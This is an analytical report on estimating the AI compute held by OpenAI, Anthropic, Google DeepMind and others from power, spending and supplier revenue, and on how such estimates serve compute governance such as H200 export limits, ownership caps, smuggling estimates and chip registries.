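OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its fleet was growing quickly, so the 2025 total reflects the fleet's average size over the year, and estimating its size in December requires the rate of spending at that time. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.64 million H100e, which is also the median of Epoch AI's spending model. At $1.30 it would rent 2.1 million,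 and at $2.00 it would rent 1.4 million.

The rental price is the weakest input when estimating compute from a cloud bill, because most contracts are private. SemiAnalysis's surveys in August 2025 imply $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Some buyers paid far more in 2026. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e and cost roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. An estimator who assumed $1.60 would infer almost 790,000 H100e from the same bill.

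CoreWeave's revenue can also be used to check the conversion from chips to dollars. Epoch AI estimated the company's fleet and assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour, Blackwells rent for $3, and customers pay for 80% of the available hours. This implied revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The test is less strict than the one for watts because an error in the assumed rents could offset an error in the assumed hours.

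For OpenAI, the power and spending estimates agree closely at the end of 2025 but less well a year earlier.

| OpenAI's compute | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, but with intervals this wide, two correct and independent models would come that close only about one time in six. The agreement is good evidence against an error of a factor of two, but it does not show that either estimate is accurate to within 6%. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's gigawatts refer to facility power, because the 1.4 million H100e implied by that reading also falls within the spending model's interval.

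### Anthropic's power and spending

OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 75% as much as OpenAI. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure and estimates that Anthropic had compute equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

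To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, got less compute from each watt, or counted its costs differently. Lower compute per watt explains a small part of it. More than half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2 chips, so its 1.19 million H100e come to 68% of OpenAI's compute, slightly below the same ratio for power.

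Anthropic's later stock market filings provide some evidence of when it spent the money. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.38 billion. If the $6.8 billion reported for the year covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, almost exactly what we would expect from steady exponential growth from 2024.

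*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026 were $8.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that $5.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Anthropic was therefore spending at a rate of around $11 billion a year at the end of 2025, or 45% of OpenAI's rate. Late growth in spending explains very little of the gap.

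Cheaper chips could explain most of the rest. If Anthropic spent $11 billion a year on 1.19 million H100e, it paid about $1.05 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI on the power-based estimate. A discount of a third is plausible for a fleet of mostly Trainium2s and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a TPU v7 costs 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. The capacity of Amazon's Project Rainier sites also suggests that Anthropic paid less than $1.60. At that price, its spending would have rented only 785,000 H100e, and those sites alone probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000, leaving little for the TPUs and Nvidia chips Anthropic also used.

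The power figure could still be wrong, because OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's strength to its own investors, so if it deliberately skewed the figure, the figure is more likely too low than too high.

Prices have since become less predictable. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. That was about half of its compute costs for the quarter, so applying an ordinary long-term price to the whole bill would overcount its chips.

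### Which estimates are independent?

The estimates of OpenAI's compute from power and from spending share few inputs. The power estimate uses a disclosed figure in gigawatts and the watts each chip needs, while the spending estimate uses reported bills and rental prices. Their agreement is therefore evidence for both, although Epoch chose to read the gigawatts as IT power partly based on what amount of compute seemed plausible.

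Site and ownership figures for xAI are not independent, because Epoch AI built its estimate of xAI's ownership from the Colossus sites. Amazon's are partly linked, because Epoch also used Amazon's sites to estimate how many chips it owns. For Google, the compute estimate for each site depends on the TPU sales model, but the power estimate does not, because an estimator can work out power from the cooling towers without any data on Broadcom.

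This makes power the better quantity to compare for Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google had chips equivalent to 3.42 million H100s (H100e) running at the end of 2025. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the average Epoch uses for TPU and Nvidia fleets, they would need about 3.4 gigawatts of IT power. The 90% interval for the running fleet corresponds to about 2.6 to 4.6 gigawatts. Omaha had 158 megawatts at the time, less than 5% of the central figure, so the comparison would require surveying dozens of buildings. It would also have to separate AI chips from ordinary servers, which need cooling too.

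If such a survey found 6 gigawatts of AI equipment, the revenue-based count would almost certainly be too low, but a survey that found only 2 gigawatts might have missed some sites. TSMC's packaging capacity is the better check for an overcount, so using both could give the estimate a lower and an upper bound.

Cloud bills cover only the part of Google's fleet that it rents out, because Google does not bill its own laboratories. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, according to Sacra. If Anthropic disclosed its annual payments and the price per chip, outsiders could calculate the minimum number of TPUs Google had running.

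## How much of a hyperscaler's compute reaches a frontier AI developer?

Even an exact count of Google's chips would not show how large a model Google DeepMind can train. Google rents some of the chips to other companies, including DeepMind's competitors, and uses others for advertising, search, translation and maps. Alphabet does not publish DeepMind's share, so outsiders have to estimate it separately.

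### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's

Epoch AI divides Google's running chips between Google Cloud and internal use, then estimates DeepMind's share of each:

DeepMind's compute = operational fleet × (Cloud share × DeepMind's share of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's share of internal use)

Part of the Cloud fleet counts as DeepMind's because Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch includes the running of finished models as well as research and training. The median inputs give

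3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = 1.57 million H100e

The full simulation has a median of 1.58 million and a 90% interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07 to 4.55 million | Inferred from Broadcom's revenue |
| Google's Nvidia chips | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95 to 1.58 million | Inferred from Nvidia's sales |
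| Share of chips running | 69% | 55% to 87% | Assumed deployment lag |
| Cloud's share | 50% | 45% to 55% | Stated by Alphabet |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud | 35% | 20% to 61% | Guess |
| DeepMind's share of internal use | 57% | 40% to 81% | Guess |

Google has disclosed only one of these inputs, the split between Cloud and internal use. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told a Morgan Stanley conference that Google expected to allocate around half of its computing capacity to Cloud in 2025. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast "just over half" for that year. Epoch notes that it is unclear whether these fractions refer to chip speed, electrical power or dollars.

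The disclosed figure also has the least effect on the result. Changing Cloud's share from 50% to 45% or 55% changes the estimate for DeepMind by only about 2%, because DeepMind's assumed shares of Cloud and internal use are not very far apart. Raising DeepMind's share of internal use from 57% to 81% would increase the estimate by a quarter.

Epoch bases the 35% on a comparison with competitors. Cloud's half of the running fleet was about 1.7 million H100e. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers, and Epoch believes Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did. Gemini's business customers therefore probably used less than half of Cloud's compute.

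Part of the evidence for the 57% comes from an expense in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which covers mostly shared AI research, along with some legal, staff and charitable costs. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch estimates that by the end of the year Alphabet was spending $15 billion to $20 billion a year on the AI research in this category. If half of that went on compute at $1 per H100e-hour, it would pay for 860,000 to 1.14 million H100e. Google's internal half was about 1.7 million H100e, so DeepMind's research alone would take up 50% to 67% of it, before counting the chips that run Gemini for consumers. Epoch thinks the true price is below $1, which would raise these percentages, but the share spent on compute could be well under half, which would lower them.

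However, Google has profitable uses for AI chips outside DeepMind. Its advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses much of its AI compute to choose which advertisements and posts to show. Epoch acknowledges that the estimates of both DeepMind shares involve "significant guesswork".

### How the uncertainty grows

The top of the 90% interval is 1.4 times the bottom for the compute Google owns, 1.7 times for the compute it is running and 2.5 times for the compute DeepMind uses. The intervals extend above and below the middle by factors of about 1.17, 1.32 and 1.59, respectively.

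If Google published an exact count of its chips, the factor for DeepMind would fall only from 1.59 to about 1.54, whereas publishing DeepMind's exact share would lower it to 1.32. Better data from Broadcom would therefore improve the estimate for DeepMind only slightly.

The figure for the end of 2024 is weaker because Google had not said how it divided its compute that year. Epoch extrapolated back from its 2025 result using a wider range for DeepMind's share, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess", and estimated 420,000 H100e (interval 214,000 to 775,000). Based on the medians, DeepMind's compute grew 3.8-fold in 2025, nearly all of which is explained by the 3.6-fold growth of Google's running fleet. The estimates therefore provide no real evidence that Google gave DeepMind a larger share.

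The uncertainty is too large to rank developers confidently. Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI rented at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found it unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Epoch's later median estimates are 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more.

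### SemiAnalysis's figure of 40%

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of all Google's compute, and Epoch presumes this includes research. That share would be 1.37 million H100e, almost as much as Epoch's estimate for everything DeepMind does.

The 40% share for training is hard to reconcile with an even split between Cloud and internal use. Training is internal, so it would take up four fifths of the internal half, leaving only about 340,000 H100e to run Gemini for consumers, produce AI answers in Google Search and serve advertisements. Adding Epoch's estimate for Gemini's business customers would bring DeepMind's share of the whole fleet to 57.5%, or nearly 2 million H100e, before counting any consumer use. That is within Epoch's interval but well above its median of 46%.

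The two figures would be easier to reconcile if Google had measured the split in dollars, because Nvidia chips cost much more per H100e than TPUs. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $27 billion on Nvidia hardware and $19 billion on TPUs in 2024 and 2025. In the extreme case where Cloud's half of that $46 billion was all Nvidia hardware, Cloud would have only about a fifth of Google's compute, and DeepMind's training could take 40% of the total and leave another 40% for other internal uses. Cloud also rents out TPUs, so the actual effect would be smaller.

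### Renting in both directions

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Some of the TPUs in Google's fleet may therefore be training Claude, a competitor to Google's Gemini. Anthropic's own TPU purchases from Broadcom will add to what it rents. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

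Google also agreed to rent roughly 280,000 H100e from SpaceX, equal to about 8% of the fleet it was running at the end of 2025. These chips appear neither in Broadcom's revenue nor in an estimate of Google's purchases from Nvidia. In the other direction, Google has a six-year, $10 billion contract to rent compute to Meta.

Rentals can change a developer's compute quickly without changing who owns the chips. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that this left roughly 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. Google's rental would reduce that to about 840,000 if SpaceX added no more chips, although Epoch expects Colossus 2 to grow.

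Some compute is hard to assign to a developer even when the owner and the renter are known. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that probably aren't included in OpenAI's published capacity. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI does not pay for them and cannot move them to research. But when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute, so Epoch counts it as Anthropic's. Compute used this way was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

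Epoch estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about half of Meta's running chips at the end of 2025 and had just under 1 million H100e, including a little rented capacity. Epoch's median estimates for Meta Superintelligence Labs, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. Most AI compute was therefore used for something other than developing or running these companies' models.

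### From a fleet to a training run

A developer also splits its chips between competing uses. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025, and the rest mostly on running models for users. The research half includes experiments, abandoned attempts and small models as well as the final training of a new model.

Anthropic has begun to publish some information about how it allocates compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Those percentages do not show how much compute went into any one model.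 *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of every job. An outsider would need records like these to trace compute from a fleet to a training run.

A single training run can use a small part of a hyperscaler's compute, as Meta's disclosures show. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2024 Meta owned 829,000 H100e, of which 562,000 were running and 248,000 served its AI laboratory. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, or about 13% of the laboratory's compute and less than 4% of what Meta owned.

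The size of a run, its training compute, also depends on how long it lasts and how efficiently the chips work:

training compute = H100e in the run × 1,979 trillion × utilisation × seconds

Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, the fraction of the rated peak that the program achieves, and Epoch AI does not model it. Epoch's estimates include rented chips that sit idle. The table applies the formula to Epoch's median for DeepMind, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation throughout.

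| Share of DeepMind's compute in one run | Duration | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 10% | 90 days | 1 × 10²⁷ operations |
| 50% | 180 days | 1 × 10²⁸ operations |

The largest result is 300 times the smallest, even though every row uses the same estimated fleet. Half of DeepMind's compute may also be spread over too many sites to use in a single run.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

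In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the training runs for most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

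Higher figures were common in public debate. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict Kaplan, who wrote only about Claude and whose "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

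Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the first training of Claude Opus 4.x took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He explained what he might have got wrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model that is used at each step) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter:

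6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10²⁶

After Anthropic's disclosure he lowered these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10²⁵

The new result is about a quarter of the old one, but Nesov only halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also cut the utilisation he assumes, from 60–70% to about 40%, and he now suspects that Anthropic trained the model with 16-bit numbers, which chips process at half the speed of 8-bit ones. An outsider who didn't know the precision could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the number of operations, even if they knew exactly which chips had trained the model, for how long and at what utilisation.

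The same arithmetic, applied to Anthropic's whole fleet, shows that hardware sets an upper limit on the size of a training run but is a poor guide to its actual size. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. Someone who assumed that Anthropic trained each model on a tenth of its fleet for 90 days would have estimated 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least seven times too high for most of its 2026 models.

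Inferring a developer's fleet from the size of its models would be just as unreliable. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million H100e-hours under the same assumptions. Even at $4.50 an hour, the high price implied by Google's deal with SpaceX, it would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A larger fleet lets a developer test more ideas, which can lead to better algorithms and make the next model cheaper to train.

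## Which questions of compute governance can these estimates answer?

Compute governance uses AI hardware to monitor or control AI development. Hardware works for this because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. A government can restrict who buys chips, as US export controls do, or regulate models trained with more than a certain number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. Pilz and colleagues add that figures on compute help governments assess their countries' competitiveness and plan electricity grids.

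These uses need very different levels of accuracy. An estimate that is 20% too high can still show how fast the world's stock of chips is growing, but it cannot reveal a hidden cluster that makes up 1% of one company's chips.

### Following global growth

Supplier revenue is good enough for tracking global growth, because a constant error cancels out of a growth rate, but an error that changes over time distorts it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. If an estimate was right at the start of a year and 20% too high at the end, 2.5-fold growth would look like 3-fold, and the doubling time would look like 7.6 months instead of 9. If the same error built up over two years, the doubling time would look like 8.3 months.

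In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the world total in its ownership dataset was about 1 million H100e too high, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed owners. The error was around 5% of the total, an amount the world adds in less than three weeks at the current rate. Someone planning power stations could ignore it, but it would matter much more to someone comparing companies, since 1 million H100e is a fifth of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

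Revenue is a less reliable indicator of where the growth takes place, because suppliers often sell to server makers in one country whose customers are in another. Epoch AI instead uses customs records to estimate national shares.

### Ranking companies

Revenue can rank the owners of AI chips when the gaps between them are large. Suppose the estimates for two companies each have a 90% interval that extends a factor of 1.17 either way, as Alphabet's does, and that their errors are independent. The factor for the ratio between them is then

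exp(√2 × ln 1.17) ≈ 1.25

If one company appears to own 25% more compute than another, there is about a 5% chance that the order is wrong. Alphabet's lead over xAI is at least sixfold, so their order is not in doubt.

Smaller gaps are harder to judge, especially among Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI assigns Amazon and Google the same share of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, about 9% each, because it has too little evidence to separate them. It considers 5% or 15% unlikely for either company, but one could still have bought much more than the other.

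A government can use supplier revenue to find out which country or cloud company has the most hardware. Ranking AI developers, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, by the largest model each can train requires the developers' own figures, which suppliers do not have.

### Testing an export rule

Export policy requires more detail, because its rules concern particular products, buyers and factories. Since 15 January 2026 the US Commerce Department has reviewed case by case applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Before then, its default was to refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions.

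The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is about 1.3 H100e. The rule also limits memory bandwidth.

Under two of the conditions, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US customers. Another condition limits exports of each product to half of what US customers have received, measured in processing performance.

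The rule includes no method for deciding whether exports divert capacity. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes one. Under its test, making new chips for China takes capacity from US customers if the chips for both need the same inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and US customers would otherwise have received chips made with that scarce input.

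Component estimates help answer questions about scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. They used only a small share of advanced logic wafers, but those wafers could still have been scarce. According to IFP, TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply.

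The memory makers had also sold out their 2026 production. An H200 needs six stacks of memory, and Nvidia's faster B200 needs eight of the same type. The stacks in 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Nvidia reportedly made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026. They used as much memory as 187,500 B200s, which would have had the compute of about 425,000 H100e. The United States would have lost 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This ratio is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory was the only bottleneck and that Nvidia would have put all of that memory into B200s.

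The third condition depends on what the factories would have made instead, which component estimates do not show. The best public evidence is a report that Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips in March 2026 to meet US demand. IFP considers it almost certain that new H200 production would take capacity from US customers.

IFP is less sure whether exporting chips already in stock, which need no more manufacturing capacity, diverts them from US customers. Epoch AI's estimates, which IFP uses, show that combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that US buyers had lost interest. However, Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, so some US customers might have bought at the Chinese price.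 By IFP's definition, even one such customer would mean that exports divert chips. Estimates of total sales can't rule that out, so IFP lists questions about orders, prices and delivery times for officials to ask the companies.

### Has the government kept to its own limit?

Outsiders can also use sales estimates to check the 50% limit on exports. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States:

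4.3 million × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 806,000

IFP's own figure is slightly lower, about 787,500. Including AMD's MI325X, IFP puts the limit at 817,000 chips, or at most about 1 million if sales or the US share were higher than estimated. The limit depends most on the assumed share of H200s. The H200 limit would be 645,000 at a 40% share and 968,000 at 60%.

In November 2026 a congressional committee released figures showing that the US government had approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The companies had asked for 3.4 million. The approved number is above IFP's central estimate of the limit but below its upper one, so the estimates cannot show whether the approvals exceeded the limit. The 3.4 million requested would clearly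 have exceeded it if they were all H200s or MI325Xs.

Export approvals also don't show how many chips have shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far.

Each applicant has to report how many units of the product it has shipped to US customers, so the government does not need an outside estimate to apply the limit. Outside estimates are more useful for scrutinising the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which gives Congress and the public a reason to want figures from other sources.

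### Checking a cap on one company

No government has capped the number of AI chips a company may own, but Alphabet's case shows how well revenue could be used to check compliance with such a cap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Alphabet's holdings at the end of 2025 is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e. An inspector could be fairly confident that Alphabet was over a cap of 4 million or under a cap of 6 million, but if the cap were 5 million, the chance of a breach would be about even.

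Alphabet's fleet grew by about 38% a quarter in 2025. At that rate, it would grow from the bottom of that interval to the top in about three months. Revenue could therefore show that a company had passed a cap, but only some months afterward. That may be enough for a warning or a request for records. It would be weak evidence for a fine, because the company could dispute the assumed price, production mix and customer share, and only the company would have the true figures.

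A company could also avoid a cap on owned chips by renting chips. A cap on the compute a developer uses would cover rented chips too, but supplier revenue is little help in estimating use.

### Finding a single training run

Detecting an undeclared training run is the most demanding use. Pilz and colleagues give xAI's Colossus 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

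10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.78 million) ≈ 32,000 H100s

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 runs from 3.07 million to 4.55 million H100e. Its width, 1.48 million, is about 46 times the size of the cluster. H100e uses 8-bit ratings, and if the developer trained the model in 8-bit format, it would need only about 16,000 H100s. The interval's width would then be 91 times the size of the cluster. A developer could also halve the number of chips by training for 180 days.

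Broadcom's revenue is just as uninformative. A cluster of 32,000 H100e is equivalent to about 13,800 TPU v7s, which would cost $166 million at $12,000 each. If Broadcom rounded the custom-chip share of its $16.7 billion of AI revenue in the third fiscal quarter of 2026 to the nearest whole percentage point, the true amount could lie anywhere in a $167 million range, so the rounding alone could hide the cluster's entire cost.

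The example assumes that the developer bought chips for the run, but a large company would not have to. The 32,000 H100e are less than 1% of Google's TPUs. Google could assign them to an undeclared project without buying anything, so no supplier's accounts would change.

Only a much larger discrepancy would show up in these estimates. Google's TPU stock would need more than 800,000 additional H100e to rise from Epoch's median estimate to above the top of Epoch's interval. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, that much compute could perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or 50 times the run in the example.

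Looking for the building would be more promising, but still difficult. Including their share of the other equipment, 32,000 H100s need about 47 megawatts of IT power, so Epoch AI's satellite survey could easily miss the site. Even an image of the right building would not show what its chips are computing.

### What the method depends on

Much of the method depends on what executives choose to tell investors. Broadcom has to publish its total revenue, but its remarks about custom chips are mostly voluntary. Nvidia's remarks about its customers show how such evidence can mislead. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". It gave no figure for the quarter ending in October, and for the next quarter it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes "hyperscalers" to include Meta and "large cloud service providers"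 to exclude it. If so, the largest customers' share fell, even though the two percentages are almost the same.

The method also works best for companies with shares on a stock exchange. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is privately owned.

The greatest weakness of these estimates for governance is that, even if they work for research, they could become less accurate once they had legal consequences. Companies are not currently trying to mislead anyone about their chip counts, but if a regulator began to enforce limits using supplier revenue, they would have a reason to make that revenue harder to interpret. They could stop giving percentages, sell chips and networking equipment at a combined price, divide orders among more design partners, or buy the memory themselves. All of this would be legal, and companies already do some of it for ordinary business reasons.

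### Smuggled chips

Supplier revenue shows that a chip was sold, but not where it went afterwards. A chip that a smuggler takes to China first appears as an ordinary sale to a server maker or cloud company. The estimate still gets the world total right but counts the chip in the wrong country.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. An error of that size can therefore make little difference to an estimate of global growth and still be decisive for export policy.

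Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains, which cover about 282,000 H100e in total. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appeared to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling.

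The detection rate is the largest uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from 10% to 80%. Confirmed smuggling of 100,000 H100e would imply a total of 125,000 H100e at an 80% detection rate and 1 million at 10%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Its median is 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first. Some of the evidence for this market is weak. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and described the sellers' stock figures as patchy and probably unreliable.

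Customs data provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips, but it is not proof, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

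These figures cover only chips that physically reached China, so they leave out chips elsewhere that Chinese companies rent over the internet. An export authority that wants to limit China's access to compute would have to track both.

### What it would take to count chips directly

Five kinds of reporting or checking could replace parts of the estimate. Each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss |
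|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports by customer and chip type | How many chips of each type each buyer received | Later resale, and whether the chips are running |
| Owner declarations | Chips owned, installed and rented out at each site | Anything the owner conceals |
| Chip registry | The current owner of each numbered chip | Transfers that nobody reports |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is in the expected region | Who is using it, and for what |
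| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are physically present | Sites that nobody has declared |

Supplier reports would remove most of the guesswork about TPUs, because Broadcom knows how many chips it delivered to Google and Anthropic. No one would have to estimate the price, the production mix or either customer's share.

The measures are stronger in combination. If suppliers and owners report separately, an authority can compare the two totals. For example, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's revenue included all the imported GPUs, and only an on-site count revealed the gap. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

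With a registry, inspectors would not have to count every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. With 37% missing, as in the Megaspeed figures, a sample of seven would be enough. The owner must not know in advance which chips will be checked, or it could borrow the missing ones for the day of the inspection.

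A location check can work by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends a coded message to the chip, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so a late answer cannot prove that the chip is far from the server.

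None of these measures would reveal the size of a training run. For that, an authority would need job records like those Dean and Larsen propose.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US export rules require a company to declare its whole stock of AI chips. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, and must document the compute used to train it. Separate EU rules from 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and installed power each year. None of these records gives the number of chips by type.

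President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a broader requirement in the United States. Companies had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 32,000 H100s in the example above perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second by their 8-bit rating, so even that order would not have covered them.

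The US government now gets reports on AI hardware mainly through export controls. Applicants under the H200 rule must submit sales figures and a list of remote users connected to China and several other countries. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

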